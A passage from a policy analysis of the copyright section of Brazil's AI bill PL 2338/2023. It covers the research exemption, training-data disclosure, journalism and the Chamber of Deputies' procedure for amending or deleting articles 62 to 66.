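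Pita objected that a levy cannot replace copyright, which is a private right that holders could still enforce in court. Schirru agrees and would keep both. Alves de Souza worried that companies would complain of paying twice and that Congress would then keep only the levy, probably at a low rate. He also warned that a law setting copyright aside would be unconstitutional. The levy would need its own bill, so it cannot fix article 65 on the current timetable.

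### Is the research exemption too narrow or too wide?

Schirru wrote his submission to the Chamber for EGEDA Brasil, which collects royalties for audiovisual rightsholders, but he defends the exemption in article 63 and argues that it excludes too much research. Universities often have ties to companies, which Brazil's Innovation Law encourages, yet any link to a for-profit AI supplier could disqualify them. He would exclude an institution only if such a supplier held a majority stake in it or had decision-making power over it. He would also define lawful access and cover researchers who work without an institution.

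The purpose clause in Article 63 is also ambiguous. It covers mining for "pesquisa e desenvolvimento de sistemas de IA" ("research and development of AI systems"). Rocha de Souza reads this as limited to building AI systems, which would exclude a historian who only searches old newspapers by computer. The phrase could also mean "research, and the development of AI systems". A small change of wording would settle which meaning applies.

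Some evidence suggests that requiring permission reduces data mining. Schirru's slides quote a 2021 study by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, who found that data mining makes up a smaller share of research in countries where academics need rightsholders' express consent. Differences in funding or computing power could explain part of that gap.

Dalton Morato, speaking for ABDR, which represents publishers and authors on copying rights, asked the Chamber to delete article 63 and keep the other four articles (Morato, 2025, *Audiência Pública Projeto de Lei 2338/2023*). He argued that the exemption fails every part of the three-step test. In his view, "automated use" by so many kinds of institution is not a special case, free use would destroy a licensing market before it could develop, and rights holders would lose fees and have no control over what happened to their works. He added that nobody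 had done an impact study to show that the exemption was necessary. The International Publishers Association's *Brazilian publishers underline value of publishing to AI* reports a similar objection under the Berne Convention and the World Trade Organization's agreement.

Morato said the exemption extends to distribution and communication to the public, but article 63 forbids institutions to display or disseminate the works. The article also excludes commercial purposes and any use that competes with the works' normal exploitation. The EU has had a research exemption with no opt-out since 2019, under the same treaties. That makes a general objection to research exemptions hard to defend, though it does not prove that Brazil's version is lawful.

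Morato's worry about control is more persuasive. A university could train a model without commercial purpose and publish it for free, and a company could then build a product on it. Article 63 does not deal with this later use. Requiring the company to pay when it commercialises the model would address the problem while keeping the university's exemption.

### What a summary could usefully contain

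*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) says the purpose of disclosure is to help creators enforce their rights or demand a deal. A summary has to be specific to do that. Branco considers a complete list of works unworkable, since many works share a title and others, such as most photographs, have none. He would have developers name the databases they used, in a standard format. California's AB 2013 takes a similar approach and calls for a "high-level summary", according to *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025).

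Schirru accepts that summaries have limits but thinks lesser-known creators need more than summaries provide if payment depends on the use of their works. The EU's official template calls for more detail about "large" datasets, those above 3% of the total size of the public datasets used for that type of content. A small label's catalogue could easily fall below that threshold.

He proposes letting rightsholders ask a company whether its training data includes their work. They would send enough information to identify the work, and the company would have to answer by a deadline or face a penalty. Brazil's data-protection law already gives people a comparable right to ask about their personal data. A composer could then find out about her own songs without the company having to publish an enormous list. The company would need a reliable way to search its training data, which is easier for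 recordings, where audio fingerprinting exists, than for paraphrased or badly labelled text.

Schirru would exempt non-commercial research models from these requests. He also wants the regulation to stop companies from using trade secrecy as a blanket excuse.

### Journalism

Although copyright protects the way a journalist writes a story, it does not protect the facts in it, as *Mineração de textos e dados na pesquisa em saúde* (Rocha de Souza, Schirru and Alvarenga, 2024) notes for works in general. Yet Branco told the council that finding the facts is the most expensive part of the job. If a newspaper spends three months exposing a fraud, a chatbot can report the fraud in different words the day the story is published, and readers have less reason to visit the newspaper.

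Alves de Souza cited figures showing that between May 2024 and May 2025, the share of news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to almost 69%, and visits from search engines to news sites fell from over 2.3 billion to under 1.7 billion. These changes coincided with the spread of AI summaries in search, but the figures do not isolate the summaries' effect. He also cited Business Insider, which lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. This is weaker evidence because most of that period came before Google's AI summaries launched widely in May 2024.

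Article 65 would pay publishers for articles used in training, and Pita stressed that journalism includes context and opinion as well as facts. Copyright also applies when a system reproduces the article itself. Alves de Souza said that ChatGPT returned the full text of a *Folha* story when his team tested it. But a licence for an article doesn't pay for the facts in it, so the Senate version of the bill would let the newspaper recover only part of its losses.

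Branco therefore asked for a separate debate about how to fund journalism. Carla Egydio, who represents journalism organisations on the council, supports a levy with clear rules for distributing the money. Pita suggested that the levy could be charged on digital advertising, and warned against any scheme that gives platforms a reason to remove news. Brazil's competition authority, Cade, is investigating Google's effect on news traffic, an inquiry that applies regardless of who owns the facts.

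Journalists also want to mine data themselves. The fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, for example, scans social networks for phrases common in disinformation. Schirru and Egydio want journalism restored to the article 63 exemption, and Pita was open to defining such uses more clearly. The exemption would still bar commercial purposes, so restoring journalism would help non-profit fact-checkers more than most newspapers.

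## Will the Chamber of Deputies remove the section?

By 5 December 2026 the Chamber had not voted on the bill, and there was no sign of a report from its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro. A business coalition has asked Congress to replace or drop the copyright rules, and a copyright lawyer has warned that deputies are discussing deleting them, but no draft has appeared. If the Chamber did delete the articles, the Senate could restore them.

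### The special committee

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. On 29 April the Chamber sent it to a special committee, a temporary body that examines one bill in place of several permanent committees. The committee, chaired by Luísa Canziani, held 12 hearings between May and September and later organised regional seminars.

The Chamber turned to copyright in September. Abinee's *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), a weekly bulletin from the electronics industry association, lists a hearing on generative AI and copyright for 2 September. A Chamber transcript records a session on generative AI, copyright and the integrity of information, which Ribeiro attended. Six deputies had requested it, including Adriana Ventura of the pro-market party Novo and Orlando Silva of the Communist Party of Brazil. Interest in the subject crosses party lines, but a deputy who requests a hearing could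 still vote either way.

The timetable slipped after the hearings. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Speaker of the Chamber, said that the text was still being prepared and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). It is unclear whether copyright was one of the points at issue. News came in July that the vote would wait until after the October elections.

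The report was still missing on 3 August, when Congress's advisory council on the media held its hearing on the bill. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said its members were waiting "anxiously" for the report, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *12ª Reunião de 2026 do Conselho de Comunicação Social* (2026). The Culture Ministry's slides from that day, *Impactos na Comunicação Social do PL 2338/2023*, describe the bill as "parked" in the special committee. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) still listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached. Attached bills move through the Chamber with the main one, and the rapporteur can take provisions from them.

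### Who has asked for what

Most of the organisations with a documented position want to change the section, and they disagree about which part.

| Who | What they want | How they asked |
|---|---|---|
| Culture Ministry | Keep the section and strengthen payment | Six proposals to the rapporteur |
| EGEDA Brasil (audiovisual rightsholders) | Keep the research exemption, widen it, and let holders ask whether a company used their work | Written submission to the committee |
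| ABDR (publishers and authors) | Delete article 63 and keep the other four | Presentation to the committee |
| Carla Egydio, for journalism organisations | Restore journalism to article 63 | Advisory council hearing |
| Instituto Millenium | Replace mandatory payment with free mining and an opt-out | Presentation to the committee |
| Coalition including the software association ABES and agribusiness groups | Adopt the European opt-out or drop the copyright rules | Position reported by The Rio Times |

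Two of the ministry's six proposals would widen the duty to pay. One would make compulsory collective management cover micro and small companies as well as individual creators, so a two-person record label would use the same channel as a singer. The other would create a licence for commercial use of an AI system's output, in addition to the payments the Senate text requires for mining, training and development. The ministry's summary doesn't make clear whether the developer or its customer would pay for this licence.

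The ministry kept up its campaign after the August hearing. On 25 September the culture minister, Margareth Menezes, and her copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, published an opinion article titled *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado* ("Copyright is an input for generative AI and must be paid for") (Menezes and Souza, 2026). But the government cannot dictate the text. Alves de Souza told the advisory council that the executive had not written the bill, that it was one participant among several, and that the Senate had left out provisions the executive supported.

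It is harder to tell what the large AI developers want done with articles 62 to 66. Google sent a government-relations manager to a Senate hearing in 2024, and Ribeiro has since visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a trip paid for with public money, according to Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*. Neither fact shows the companies' positions on the articles. The trade associations' positions may differ from the developers', because the associations' members include both companies that would pay for training data and companies that only buy finished systems.

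### Is there a plan to delete it?

Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Instituto dos Advogados Brasileiros (the Brazilian lawyers' institute), warned on 8 July 2026 that there was a discussion in the Chamber aimed at removing all or part of the section. The institute is separate from IAB Brasil, the digital advertising association that shares its initials. Her document is an *indicação*, a motion asking the institute to take up a subject, so it is not yet the institute's formal opinion.

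Gandelman names no deputy or party and cites no draft. Her motion is reasonable evidence that people close to the bill thought deletion was possible, but not of how many deputies supported it. The coalition's demand is better documented but less specific. The coalition would accept an opt-out instead of removal, and its members do not sit in Congress, so a deputy would have to propose either one.

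Ribeiro's view of the section is unclear. Prado's article of 27 November describes him as favouring looser rules for AI, but it is critical of him and is mostly about a different bill, which would give the competition authority Cade more power over digital platforms. In the same article, a director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accuses him of emptying the AI bill of its content. The accusation comes from an opponent and doesn't mention copyright.

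Prado also points to Ribeiro's work on Redata, a package of tax breaks for data centres that would cost an estimated R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. Motta made Ribeiro its rapporteur in February. Support for the tax breaks is a poor guide to anyone's position on copyright, because the federal government proposed Redata and also wants article 65 made stronger. Still, a deputy who wants data centres in Brazil may well listen to the argument that article 65 would drive them away.

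Even if Ribeiro isn't hostile to the section, he could drop it as the most disputed part of the bill to help the rest pass. Egydio told the council that payment had perhaps come to be seen as the bill's biggest obstacle. But the section helped win artists' support in the Senate, and Motta wants an agreement with the Senate before proceeding. Rewriting article 65 looks at least as likely as removing the whole section, since the government and several critics already agree on some changes, such as requiring payment for training only when the AI is generative.

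### What happens after a deletion

Article 65 of the Constitution (not article 65 of the bill) governs how a bill moves between the two houses. The Senate passed this bill first, so the Chamber is the reviewing house and has three choices.

1. If it approves the Senate text unchanged, the bill goes to the President.
2. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate.
3. If it rejects the whole bill, Congress shelves it.

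Removing articles 62 to 66 counts as an amendment. It could happen in Ribeiro's report, which will probably be a complete replacement text, or later on the floor. The Chamber's rules let a party with at least five deputies demand a separate vote on a passage. Opponents could use this rule to try to remove the section if Ribeiro keeps it, and supporters could use it to seek a vote on the Senate's wording if he leaves it out. A simple majority decides, as long as at least 257 of the 513 deputies are present.

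Under its own rules, the Senate could then accept or reject the Chamber's changes but not modify them. It treats a replacement text as a series of amendments and votes on them provision by provision, unless senators agree to group them. Senators could therefore accept the Chamber's new rules on high-risk systems but reject the deletion of the copyright section. In that case, the section's five articles would return in their 2024 wording.

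The Senate could restore articles that the Chamber deletes, but it could not improve them. Suppose the Chamber deletes article 65 and the Senate wants payment to apply to models trained abroad, as the government has proposed. The Senate could only restore the old article or accept its deletion, so the extra rule would need a new bill. Anyone who wants a better version of the section has to get it through the Chamber, so Ribeiro's report matters as much to the Culture Ministry as to the coalition that would drop the section.

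The procedure also gives Motta a reason to negotiate first. If the Chamber deletes the section without the Senate's agreement, senators can restore it by an ordinary majority.

Once both houses have finished with the bill, the President can sign it or veto all or part of it. A partial veto must remove at least a complete article, paragraph or item. For example, the President could veto article 65 and leave the right to prohibit in article 64, or veto only the paragraph of article 65 that contains the reciprocity rule. Congress can override a veto with the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators.

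Deputies could also move the copyright section into a separate bill, which is close to what Senator Marcos Rogério wanted in 2024. The Chamber's rules allow this if the section can stand on its own. The copyright rules would then have to start again and could no longer pass as part of the AI bill.

### If the bill is still waiting in 2027

The ordinary legislative year ends on 22 December, and the Chamber's current four-year term ends on 31 January 2027. To vote before then, deputies could approve an urgency request, which needs 257 votes and would let them hear the rapporteur's opinion directly on the floor.

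If the deputies don't vote on the bill before the legislature ends, it will remain alive, because the Chamber's rules shelve most unfinished bills at that point but exempt those that came from the Senate. The special committee will end with the legislature, as all temporary committees do. The next Speaker could create another one, with a new chair and rapporteur or the same people if they are still deputies, or could take the bill to the floor under urgency. The 2025 hearings would remain on the record, but a new rapporteur would not have to follow them.

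The Senate will also change, because the October 2026 elections filled 54 of its 81 seats and the winners take office on 1 February 2027. A deletion after that date would go to a different Senate from the one that approved articles 62 to 66 in December 2024 without a roll call on copyright, so the claim that the Senate would restore its own text weakens with time. A new presidential term also begins on 5 January 2027, so the government's six proposals may need renewed backing.

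### What the law would be without the section

Deleting the section would leave existing copyright intact, because none of its five articles amends the Copyright Law. Users would still need prior authorisation, and the Berne and Rome conventions and authors' constitutional right over their works would still apply. Gandelman says deletion would remove rightsholders' protection and put at risk rights that the Constitution and these conventions guarantee, which is too strong if it refers to existing copyright. Creators would lose the new rights to disclosure and payment, and the express right to prohibit training. Article 2 of the bill, which lists copyright protection among the foundations of AI regulation, would stay unless the Chamber changed it too. A judge could use it to interpret the law, but it would not entitle anyone to a fee.

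For commercial developers, deletion would leave most of the legal risk in place. Alves de Souza counts at least seven breaches of the Copyright Law for each work and each use in unauthorised training and in the answers a system later generates:

- copying the work when mining it;
- copying it again when splitting the text into tokens, the small units that a model processes;
- including it in a database;
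- breaking technical locks;
- interfering with information that identifies the rightsholder;
- making a derivative work;
- violating moral rights, which include the author's right to credit and to the integrity of the work.

The claims about copying and databases are the strongest, since article 29 of the Copyright Law lists both acts. Others depend on the facts. Alves de Souza reasons that developers must have broken technical locks because they collected everything on the internet, but an open web page may have no lock to break. It is also debatable whether a model that has learned from a novel is a derivative work. A developer would still have to defend the first copies, and deleting the section would give it no new exception.

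In the earlier example of a model trained on 10,000 recordings, the commercial developer would owe payment to 8,000 holders under the Senate text if nobody refused. Without the section, it would owe no statutory payment but would need permission from all 10,000 holders for copying in Brazil. The 2,000 holders in Country B, whom the reciprocity rule bars from charging, could then charge for that permission. The public university would lose the most, because Article 63 would have let it use every recording without asking. After deletion, it would need 10,000 permissions or a court willing to recognise an unwritten exception.

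Training abroad would remain a gap, as it is under the Senate's version of article 65. A claim over output would be easier to bring in Brazil, for instance when a chatbot gives a Brazilian user the full text of a newspaper story.

Deletion would also make claims harder to prove, because without article 62 a composer would have no published summary to start from. A Brazilian judge can order a company to produce documents and can shift the burden of proof to the side with better access to the evidence. But the composer would have to sue first, with enough evidence to persuade the judge that her songs were probably in the dataset. Claims for damages outside a contract also generally expire after three years, so some claims over models trained in 2023 may already be too late, depending on whether the period runs from the copying or from its discovery.

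Removing only part of the section could leave creators worse off than removing all of it. If the Chamber deleted article 65 and kept article 64, the law would give copyright holders a right to prohibit training without mentioning authorisation or payment. A developer could then argue more convincingly that training requires neither until a holder objects, which is close to the European rule that the business coalition wants. If the Chamber deleted the whole section, the law would contain no text to support that argument. The Chamber could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that preserves the need for authorisation.

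### Leaving it to the courts

Egydio told the council that the choice was between Congress and the judges. She said Brazil does not yet have enough court decisions to show how the Copyright Law applies to AI training across different kinds of work, and that she would prefer Congress to decide.

*Folha de S.Paulo*'s suit against OpenAI was the case most likely to decide whether training infringes Brazilian copyright and whether copying on foreign servers counts, but it ended in a settlement that binds only the two parties and leaves both questions open. The Culture Ministry fears that without a law, only the largest media companies will obtain settlements like this one or licences like that of *O Estado de S. Paulo*. This is plausible, because suing or negotiating with OpenAI costs a small newspaper about as much as a large one and is worth far less to it.

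The government's Marina Pita made a related point at the August hearing by comparing AI with Napster. The record companies were strong enough to beat the file-sharing service in court and refuse it licences. In AI, she argued, the rightsholders are the weaker side, so a licensing market will form quickly only if a law pushes it. Her argument fits freelance illustrators better than major labels, which have large catalogues and their own lawyers.

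If the Chamber removes the section, separate bills could replace some of it. PL 5005/2025 deals with digital imitations, a subject close to article 66. A law on imitations could help a singer whose voice someone has cloned, but it would do less for a songwriter whose catalogue went into a training dataset and whose name and voice never appear in the output.
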